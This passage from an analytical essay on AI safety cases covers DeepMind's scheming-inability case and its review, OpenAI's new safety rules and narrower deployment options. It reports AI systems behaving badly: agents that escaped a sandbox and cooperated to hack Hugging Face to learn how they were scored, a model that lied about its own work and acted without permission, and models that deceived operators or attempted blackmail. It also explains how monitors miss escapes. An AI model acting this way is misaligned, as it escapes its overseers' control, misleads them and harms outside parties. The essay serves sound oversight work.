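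P(leak) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_12 + u.

If the evidence limits each p_i to 0.05%, the 12 listed ways add up to 0.6%, and the main claim holds only if u is below 0.4%. More tests of those 12 ways can't show that u is that low, just as more tests of familiar tasks can't lower the share of tasks that are untested.

The safety officer can improve claim A by listing exits instead of abilities. Records can leave the firm only through an outgoing email, a shared folder, a printer or some other connection that the firm's engineers set up. Even if the agent has an unexpected ability, it still has to use one of those exits. The list of exits is therefore easier to complete than a list of abilities, although engineers can miss an exit. The agent's abilities still matter, because an agent that is good at persuasion may get an employee to approve an email that she should have stopped. An agent with few exits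 is also less useful, because it can't do every computer task.

### Unable, prevented or unwilling

Claim B is an argument from inability. It is fairly easy to check, because the tester doesn't need to know what the model is aiming at, only that it can't do a particular thing. But the argument no longer holds when the model improves. OpenAI could no longer make this argument about the most serious cyberattacks after 7 August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the critical level.

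The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have sufficient safeguards during development. So once a model has such an ability, OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient, because it can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability.

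Claim C is an argument of this kind, that the model could cause the harm but filters, permissions or isolation prevent it. Evidence about safeguards also goes out of date, because a control that stopped last year's model may not stop this year's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company tries to keep up by having its strongest models attack its own containment systems. A model in training may become stronger than any model that has tested those systems, so OpenAI's September guidelines call for attacks by versions saved during the same training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Some developers also argue that people or software outside the model will notice harmful actions in time to stop them, but this becomes harder to show as the actions become harder to understand.

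A developer can also argue from disposition, meaning that the model could cause the harm and might get the chance, but wouldn't do it. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that is assessing OpenAI's models, has divided an argument of this kind into four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' control.
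- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason its way to subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

The claims depend on one another. The third depends on the fourth, because a record with no known attempts is little evidence of safety if nobody would have noticed an attempt. The second depends on whether the model can detect that it is being tested, and models have been getting better at that.

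A developer also can't argue that a new model will behave well because the previous one did. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The new model was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The tests did catch the decline, which counts in their favour.

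As a model becomes more capable, its safety case therefore depends more and more on the model's disposition, for which the evidence is hardest to interpret. Arguments that the model is unable to cause harm fail first, and safeguards then have to work against a more capable model.

### What reviewers found in DeepMind's case

An argument from inability can sometimes cover harms that nobody has listed. If every harm of some kind requires a certain ability, a developer can test for that one ability and rule out all of them. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in 2025 for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Their case concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it has a simple logical form. Let H be severe harm from scheming, S the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled people, and A enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge of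 what the model is and how people oversee it. The case is

H requires both S and A; the model lacks S or lacks A; therefore not H.

The safety case is logically valid, so whether it is sound depends on whether its two premises are true. It does not require a list of what the model could do to the world.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that requires reviewers to search for "defeaters", doubts that could change the conclusion. They praised the clear claim and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests, and called the case unusually open about its structure.

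The reviewers mainly objected to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported this premise by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. As counterexamples, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 when a faulty program sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. At both companies, one bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

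The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks because the loss fell below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is a loss of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike outage passes that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The outage was an accident, which arguably makes it more worrying, since a saboteur could pass off similar damage as carelessness. All this shows that the first premise lacked support, though not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The claim that the case covered unlisted harms rested on that premise.

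The reviewers also couldn't tell which system the case covered. "The AI model" might mean the language model alone, or the model with its tools, long-term memory and filters. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", but didn't say whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail. The same model could do far more damage if it were deployed across all of Google.

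DeepMind had not assigned a level of criticality either. Safety engineers usually decide how rigorous a case must be by considering how bad the harm could be, how often people will be exposed to it, and whether anyone could control the situation. Car makers combine these factors into a formal grade, and a steering system needs much stronger evidence than a radio. The reviewers themselves estimated that DeepMind's case probably called for high rigour.

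The reviewers found little in the safety case about how long it would remain valid. This matters more than it would for a bridge, because DeepMind is working to give its models some of the abilities that the case assumes they lack, such as understanding their own situation, which makes a model a better assistant. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

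They saw only what DeepMind had published, so the company may have documents that fill some of these gaps. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make decisions or had written it as research. If it was research, some of the missing parts are forgivable, but nobody should cite it as the reason the model was safe to use.

### Safety built in or found by testing

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, leave out much of what makes safety cases work in other industries. Developers borrow the method because it has worked for aircraft and nuclear plants. In those industries, engineers begin the case at the start of development and keep revising it until they retire the system. They can argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of how they designed it, with tests as part of the evidence. In safety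 cases for AI, developers often argue instead that they looked for problems in a finished model and found none.

This is a fair description of many cases, but the remedy has limits. An aircraft designer can say which decision prevents a crack from spreading. The developer of a general-purpose model can usefully record which data it left out and which behaviour it rewarded, but it can't derive the model's abilities from those records. Lee and colleagues start from this difference, because traditional safety cases assume clear boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing.

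Lee and colleagues respond with templates made for AI. One is for repeated updates, so that new test results and newly discovered abilities lead to changes in the case. Another is for tasks with no agreed correct answer, where the developer argues that the AI does no worse than whatever it replaces. Their example is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Comparing it with human evaluators is sensible, but the comparison covers only the harms that someone measures in both. A hidden instruction in a bid might change the AI's ranking without affecting a person's, and a study that compared only average accuracy could miss this. The templates make a case easier to update and give a developer a place to record a new ability once somebody has found it, but they can't show how many abilities remain to be found.

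Even the system that a safety case covers can be hard to define. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long explains that an engineer first draws a boundary around the parts of the world that count as the system, usually those the designer controls. A boundary that is too small leaves out some risks, while one that is too large makes the engineer responsible for things she can't control. Long argues that drawing this boundary for advanced AI raises unsolved scientific problems. For example, an agent might write a program, leave it running on a rented server and then shut down. If the program causes harm a month later, it isn't obvious whether it was ever part of the system.

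Another objection comes from Greenblatt, an alignment researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, who believes that writing safety cases has bad effects on how developers think and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to write a document concluding that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons to conclude otherwise. Safety engineers know this danger well and call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues reply that developers who make a case properly start from the hazards and collect evidence throughout development.

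Supporters of safety cases claim less than a guarantee. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early paper by Buhl and colleagues, asks developers to explain why they think their systems are "safe enough", by which it means only that the risk isn't unacceptable. The request covers development, including training, as well as deployment, so the complaint that safety cases come too late applies less to this paper than to some others. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it discusses the whole life of a system, though only briefly. Buhl and colleagues also admitted that it was still largely unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like.

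This answers critics who reject safety cases because they don't provide certainty, but not the reviewers who couldn't find out which system DeepMind's case was about. Still, the review of DeepMind's case is probably the best argument for safety cases. Because DeepMind had written out its premises, outsiders could identify the one that needed most support and look for counterexamples. They couldn't have done that with only a table of benchmark scores and an assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

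### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Such a test is acceptable only if the agents can't reach real targets, and OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the test environment would contain them whatever they did.

Isolation also failed between the agents. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Someone listing the hazards of a hacking test would probably have included an escape, but would have been less likely to include hundreds of agents cooperating to attack an unrelated company to learn how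 they were scored.

The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and the company made it public on the 16th. OpenAI did not find until the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. So when isolation failed, no other safeguard stopped the attack in time.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, the incident made OpenAI realise that its safety assumptions had been too weak, and the company announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also strengthened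 the isolation of untrusted code, tightened network restrictions, reduced accounts' default access and extended its monitoring.

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced these changes, isolation failed again. A research model in training gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a research job within 35 seconds. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, The Insider reports. Because isolation failed twice in three months, any safety case now needs to treat it as a separate claim, with evidence and an estimated failure rate, rather than assume it as an engineer might have before July.

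In November, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone", and that it now uses several layers of protection. Whether the layers help depends on how their failures are related:

P(unnoticed escape) = P(escape) × P(monitors miss it, given an escape).

Suppose agents escape in 1 run out of 100, and monitors miss 1 in 20 of the escapes that testers stage. If real escapes are no harder to notice, 1 run in 2,000 ends in an unnoticed escape. But an agent skilled enough to escape may also be better than the testers at avoiding attention. If monitors miss half of the real escapes, the figure is 1 in 200, ten times higher. When a safety case relies on multiplying two low failure rates, reviewers should therefore ask how the second was measured.

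### What OpenAI promises, and what others do

On 28 September, eight days after the second escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". OpenAI, which sells the models, thus comes close to accepting the second step of the four-step argument. It concludes that its safety cases will fall short of the older industries' standard for now, but not that it should stop building the models.

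*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines. The team that wants to train a model writes a case covering alignment, containment and monitoring. Another staff member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If a later discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, OpenAI is supposed to pause every affected training run.

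The dissent is a good defence against paper safety because it gives someone the job of doubting the case. But the author of the dissent and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the habit of listing risks one by one, which is the weakness of claim A in the office agent's case.

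The September guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside OpenAI. On 18 November the company extended the scheme in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before release. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. As the model gets more access to the world, OpenAI must rely more on alignment and on controls on the surrounding system. This answers part of Feakins and colleagues' complaint, since the reviews begin well before release. However, the safety case then depends more on the model's disposition at the stages where a failure would reach more people.

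On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, and they could raise the limits as safety methods improved. The first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as accepting that interpreting such standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

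To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI wants to use perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss that training reduces. If L is the average loss per token, then

perplexity = e^L,

so a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers perplexity from about 7.4 to 6.7. It is attractive as a common measure because it changes smoothly, but like the loss, it may hardly move when a model masters a rare and dangerous skill. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify the figures that OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

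Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's other claims. In November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four can get unreleased models, training data, source code and conversations with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they don't have the same access as employees, which Altman had promised.

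Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, so Anthropic has a form of outside review too. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for laws that require risk assessments and independent testing, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Amodei doesn't guarantee safety. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. A hospital director or a regulator could usefully ask how a developer knows that the risks are very small.

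### Questions for a reviewer

1. What decision does the case support, and what result would have led the developer to decide differently? If no result would have, the case is probably paper safety.
2. Which system does it cover? The answer should name the model version, its tools, its memory, its filters and the accounts it can use.
3. Who will use the system, for what, and under what conditions? A case for 20 researchers doesn't cover 185,000 employees.
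4. Which harms does the case cover, how large are they, and how often may they happen? The worse the harm, the stronger the evidence should be.
5. How did the authors compile their list of hazards, and what protects people from a hazard that isn't on it? "We tested the model widely" leaves u unknown. "The agent has only these four exits" is a better answer, if someone who didn't build the exits has checked them.
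6. If the case depends on an inability, did the testers get the model's best effort, including after further training? Is the developer now trying to teach the model the missing ability?
7. If it depends on safeguards, what happens when the most important one fails? The tests of the others should include that situation.
8. If it depends on the model's disposition, what would the results have looked like if the model had recognised every test? If they would have looked the same, they are weak evidence.
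9. When does the case expire, and which events end it sooner? A new model version, a new tool or a serious incident should each require a fresh review.
10. Who tried to refute the case, what could they see, and which of their objections remain unanswered?

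## Deciding what to deploy when no guarantee can be had

A hospital director who finds no guarantee in a developer's safety case still has to decide what to install. She could buy a narrow system or make a general-purpose model narrower. She could also use the model only to write software that someone can verify, or accept it without a guarantee, as she accepts new staff. Roel Dobbe would often recommend that she build something simpler, but that has drawbacks too.

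### Buying a narrow system

Gary Marcus recommends narrow systems partly because he thinks they are safer. In a New York Times article quoted in Goforth's *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, he writes that the industry has been unable to guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions, and that models in studies have deceived their operators and attempted blackmail. He argues that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving software "won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower".

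He is right about this kind of misbehaviour. AlphaFold outputs the positions of atoms, so it can't blackmail anyone. A narrow task also makes evidence easier to collect. Waymo could combine its miles into one safety record because its cars did much the same job throughout.

In the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) distinguish AI systems by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold has only intelligence, and a robotic lawnmower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both, but they consider its risk of escaping human control negligible because it could only drive. They expect systems with all three properties to be the hardest to control.

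However, a system can stay under control and still do great harm. The program that caused Knight Capital's losses only placed orders. Narrow systems can also help people who want to cause harm. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described a program that designed drug molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. They changed it to prefer toxic ones, and in less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers had worked with such programs for years without considering this misuse, so people can fail to list a serious hazard even for a narrow system.

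### Many bounded services

One narrow system can't replace a general-purpose model, but thousands together might. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that advanced AI could consist of many services instead of one all-purpose agent. Each service would deliver bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time, according to the summary in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021). A translation service, for example, would translate a contract and then stop. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could grow to cover almost any task.

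Drexler limits what each service does, but not what it knows. He argues that broad knowledge of the world can make a translator better without making it less safe. His services could therefore contain general-purpose models, which AlphaFold doesn't. But then somebody has to keep the model to its task, because a translator that produces free text might follow an instruction hidden in a contract instead of translating it.

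One objection is that all these services together make a general system. Drexler agrees, and presents this as the point of the proposal. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C in Comprehensive AI Services "does the work of the G in AGI". The four-step argument then applies to the collection. A developer may be able to test 50 services one by one, but a job can pass through three different services in 117,600 possible sequences, and customers will think of combinations that the developer didn't.

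Safe parts can also be unsafe together. Song and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among people may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave a little differently from people. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work separately, but hundreds of them cooperated. Drexler's list of risks includes bad actors, addictive applications and services that make dangerous agents easier to build. He also writes that the conditions that would prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services need further study.

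Dividing the work between services still helps, because it creates points where an operator can check what passes from one service to the next. A single agent that reads a contract, judges it and pays the supplier has no such points unless someone adds them.

### When the general model is better at the job

A narrow tool may also perform worse than a general one. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, and it conflicts. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; later version in Nature Medicine, 2026) compared general-purpose models with tools made for doctors. On US medical licensing questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, while the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%. On realistic medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the clinical tools 62.6% and 61.3% (EMARKETER, *GPT, Gemini,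 and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*).

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to real clinical questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote each answer. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 and GPT-5.5 scored −21, with Claude and Gemini slightly below zero.

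Neither study settles the matter. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the evaluation. In the study by Vishwanath and colleagues, the graders were 12 doctors from one institution, and a reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) wrote that flaws in the first version undermined its conclusions. The real questions in that study came from a hospital's or company's own version of ChatGPT, while those in the study by Feng and colleagues came from OpenEvidence. So each kind of product did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask that kind of product. This may be a coincidence, but a hospital would do well to test both on questions from its own wards. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, notes that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients'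 health.

Studies comparing general models with models given extra medical training mostly favour the general ones. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because developers had built the medical models on outdated ones. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) found that general models matched the medical ones in some cases and beat them in others.

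More important for safety, the clinical tools are language models too, as TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* points out. A hospital that chooses OpenEvidence because it is specialised may get better sources, but it doesn't get a system like AlphaFold, whose possible outputs an engineer can describe in advance.

The general model is also usually cheaper, because a firm can start with a prompt instead of collecting labelled examples. A buyer may still prefer to pay for the narrow system, since some of that money goes toward the definitions and measurements needed to argue that it is safe.

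### Keeping knowledge out of a model

A developer can narrow what a model learns by removing text on a dangerous subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used another model to compile a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter deleted every document that contained two or more of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A milder filter, used only for the last part of training, had a small classifier read the suspicious documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

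The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of biology questions, after removing those that other models could answer from the options alone. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing would score 25%. In a version of the test that didn't show the options together, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

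The filtered models also resisted being taught the missing subjects, even after the team fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about those subjects. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. But 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of what the models had been trained on, and the attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could go further. O'Brien and colleagues think good data might be harder to get than computing power. The documents and questions the team used had cost their makers more than $200,000.

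A prompt can supply the knowledge that filtering removed. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. A filtered model answered well when it received the relevant summary along with the question, even though it had not learned the facts in training. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore find what its developer removed. This matters less if the user could have found the same page without the model. A developer that keeps control of its model can also put the missing material in a database and give only trusted researchers access to it.

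Filtering seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. Other teams removed toxic text from the training data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular facts. Their own results come from fairly small models that had not been trained as chatbots, so a frontier model trained on filtered data may not be equally ignorant. It might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained.

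Filtering can support a claim that a model lacks certain knowledge, at least until someone supplies it, but it doesn't address abilities that nobody thought to filter out.

### Removing abilities after training

Filtering training data can't change a model that is already trained, so developers also try to remove abilities from finished models. One method, circuit breaking, trains small additions to the network that scramble its internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering when models were asked ordinary questions. Unlike filtering, it also stopped models from using dangerous information in the prompt.

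But the ability is still in the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its own discharge letters might disable the safeguard without knowing it. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the answer in the prompt. A developer can therefore claim only that removal makes an ability harder to reach, provided that nobody retrains the model.

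### Restricting tools and role

An operator can limit what a model is connected to, even without being able to change what it knows. This can guarantee limits on which systems the model can reach, but only if the isolation works, and it failed twice at OpenAI in 2026.

Instructions are a much weaker way to restrict a model's role, because text from a user or a supplier's PDF can conflict with them. Even fine-tuning didn't keep AI Dungeon to fantasy games. A buyer should ask which restrictions hold even if the model ignores its instructions.

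Restricting a model's tools also can't ensure that its permitted output is good. A model that can only write text for a doctor to read may still give her a wrong diagnosis.

### Deploying a program instead of the model

A general-purpose model can write programs, such as software that assigns a hospital's nurses to shifts, and a program is often much easier to verify than the model that wrote it. Song and colleagues list this approach, verifiable program synthesis, among the ways to build systems guaranteed to meet their specifications.

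1. People write a formal specification. Every roster must have at least four nurses on each shift, and no nurse may work two shifts in a row. If the program reports that no such roster exists, this must be true.
2. The model writes a program, along with a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible staff list.
3. A small, trusted program checks the proof. If the check fails, the model tries again.
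4. The hospital installs the program and disconnects the model.

The last part of the specification is necessary because a program that always answered "no roster exists" would satisfy the other rules. With that part included, the hospital has the strongest kind of guarantee without needing to know anything about the model's other abilities. The model may be able to write persuasive letters or attack networks, but the hospital installs only the program, so those abilities are not deployed. This is stricter than the gatekeeper design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where the model keeps running.

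The proof covers only the requirements people wrote down. If nobody specified that each shift on the children's ward needs a nurse trained to treat children, the program may produce a roster without one. A misaligned model could also pick unfair rosters that the rules permit, for example by always giving the same nurses the night shifts. The hospital can add rules against either problem, but only if someone has thought of it.

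For tasks like this, the technique is already fairly practical. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27% of the time in Lean, which mathematicians also use. A failed attempt isn't dangerous, because the checker rejects it. But the models were given finished specifications, and writing those is often the hardest part.

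The method doesn't work for some tasks because nobody can write either the specification or the program. Song and colleagues give the example of a physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket. She can usually write a program that applies her discovery, but not one that captures how she recognises her mother's face. Language models have a similar limitation. A model can write a sorting program, but it can't write a short program that summarises a witness statement as well as the model itself does, because that skill depends on millions of facts and associations spread through its parameters.

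Researchers can sometimes extract a program from a trained network. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and automatically converted the networks for 32 of those tasks into readable code. Nobody has done anything similar for a whole language model. Many jobs will need both a model and a small verified program, as the invoice processor does.

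### Accepting a model as employers accept people

For many jobs, no narrow system does the work well and there is no specification to verify a system against. Employers hire people for these jobs, and they have no guarantee about those people either. Smith (2026) argues in *The Guarantee Is a Chimera* that we can't guarantee that a person will never cross a red line, and that the same reasons rule out a guarantee for neural networks.

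A surgeon resembles such a model in several ways. Nobody wrote a specification for her, and she learned from a vast and mostly undocumented mixture of books, conversations and experience. Her employer can't inspect her brain, and her examinations covered only a sample of what she will meet at work. She also has many abilities that her job doesn't require, including some dangerous ones. A hospital that insisted on proof of her safety would have no surgeons, and some of its patients would die as a result. So it seems right to judge a model by whether it does more or less harm than the person who would otherwise do the work. If it does less, refusing to deploy it for lack of a guarantee harms the people the guarantee was meant to protect.

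The comparison with employees is a good argument against refusing every system that lacks a guarantee. It doesn't show that a particular model is as safe as a particular employee, and there is reason to doubt that they fail in the same way. A programmer who gets into the habit of writing insecure code doesn't usually start giving toxic answers to questions about marriage, but GPT-4o did something like this after it was fine-tuned to write insecure code.

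Experience with people also makes short tests of them more informative. A driving examiner can learn a lot in 40 minutes because he already knows how people generalise. He doesn't need to check whether a candidate who stops for pedestrians would also stop for one in a costume. Nobody has that background knowledge about a new model, and the next version may behave differently again.

The law also treats surgeons and models differently. A surgeon who harms a patient through recklessness can lose her licence or go to prison, and she knows this when she decides how careful to be. A model can't be penalised in these ways, but courts can make the developer or the hospital pay, which gives them a reason to be careful, as it does for makers of lifts and medicines. This works only if the company can afford to pay for the harm and someone can establish who was responsible.

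### Ten thousand workers and ten thousand copies

The biggest difference is that an employer who hires 10,000 people gets 10,000 different people, while a company that runs 10,000 copies of a model gets the same one each time. Suppose that each worker, human or artificial, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. The expected number of mistakes is the same in both cases:

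10,000 × 0.001 = 10 per day.

If the failures are independent, almost every day has between 0 and 25 mistakes. The chance of 100 or more on one day is about 1 in 10^62, so it will never happen. At the other extreme, suppose the copies always fail together. Then on 999 days out of 1,000 nothing goes wrong, and on the remaining day all 10,000 fail. Over a year of 250 working days, the chance of at least one such day is

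1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22%.

A hospital system can probably cope with ten serious mistakes a day, but it can't cope with 10,000, because it has limited staff and equipment to correct them. Most tests measure the average failure rate, which is the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the hospital system could cope.

Real copies lie somewhere in between, since they receive different inputs and their answers vary. But even a weak connection matters when there are many of them. If N workers each fail with probability p, and any two failures have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

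N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 10,000 workers and a correlation of only 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 101, so the standard deviation is about ten times as large as it would be for independent workers. An attacker can raise the correlation, because a prompt that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

People sometimes all make the same mistake too, as when doctors in many countries prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women before anyone connected it with birth defects. Identical copies of an AI system have one advantage over people, since a developer can correct them all with a single update. But a bad update spreads just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's did.

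An operator can reduce the danger by giving an update to 1% of the copies first, keeping the previous version ready, and limiting how many actions the copies can together take per hour. Using models from several developers may also help, but probably less than if they failed independently, since separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

A director who accepts a model without a guarantee of safety should ask for what she would want from an employee: a record in the same kind of work, limited access at first, and someone who is accountable for mistakes. She also needs a plan for when every copy of the model makes the same mistake at once.

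### Which option suits which work

The choice depends mostly on how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. An estimate of severity has to include the harm from all copies of the system that might fail together. A €50 error by one clerk is minor, but the same error by 10,000 copies would cost €500,000.

| Possible harm | Can people undo it? | Example | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
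| Minor | Yes | Drafting internal emails | General-purpose model without a guarantee; check a sample of its work |
| Minor per case | No | Sending letters to customers | General-purpose model with few tools, a daily limit, and human approval of unusual letters |
| Severe | Yes, if noticed in time | Changing a company's payroll | Verified program where people can write the rules; otherwise a model behind simple checks, with gradual release and a tested way to reverse changes |
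| Severe, with rules that people can write down | No | Locking train doors | Narrow system or verified program; a general-purpose model may help write it but doesn't run it |
| Severe, with no adequate written rules | No | Deciding whether to remove a child from a family | A person decides; a model may find documents or suggest questions, if its errors are measured and the person has time to check |
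| Mass casualties | No | Designing changes to a dangerous virus | No deployment for this work; filter the knowledge from models sold for other purposes, and restrict their tools |
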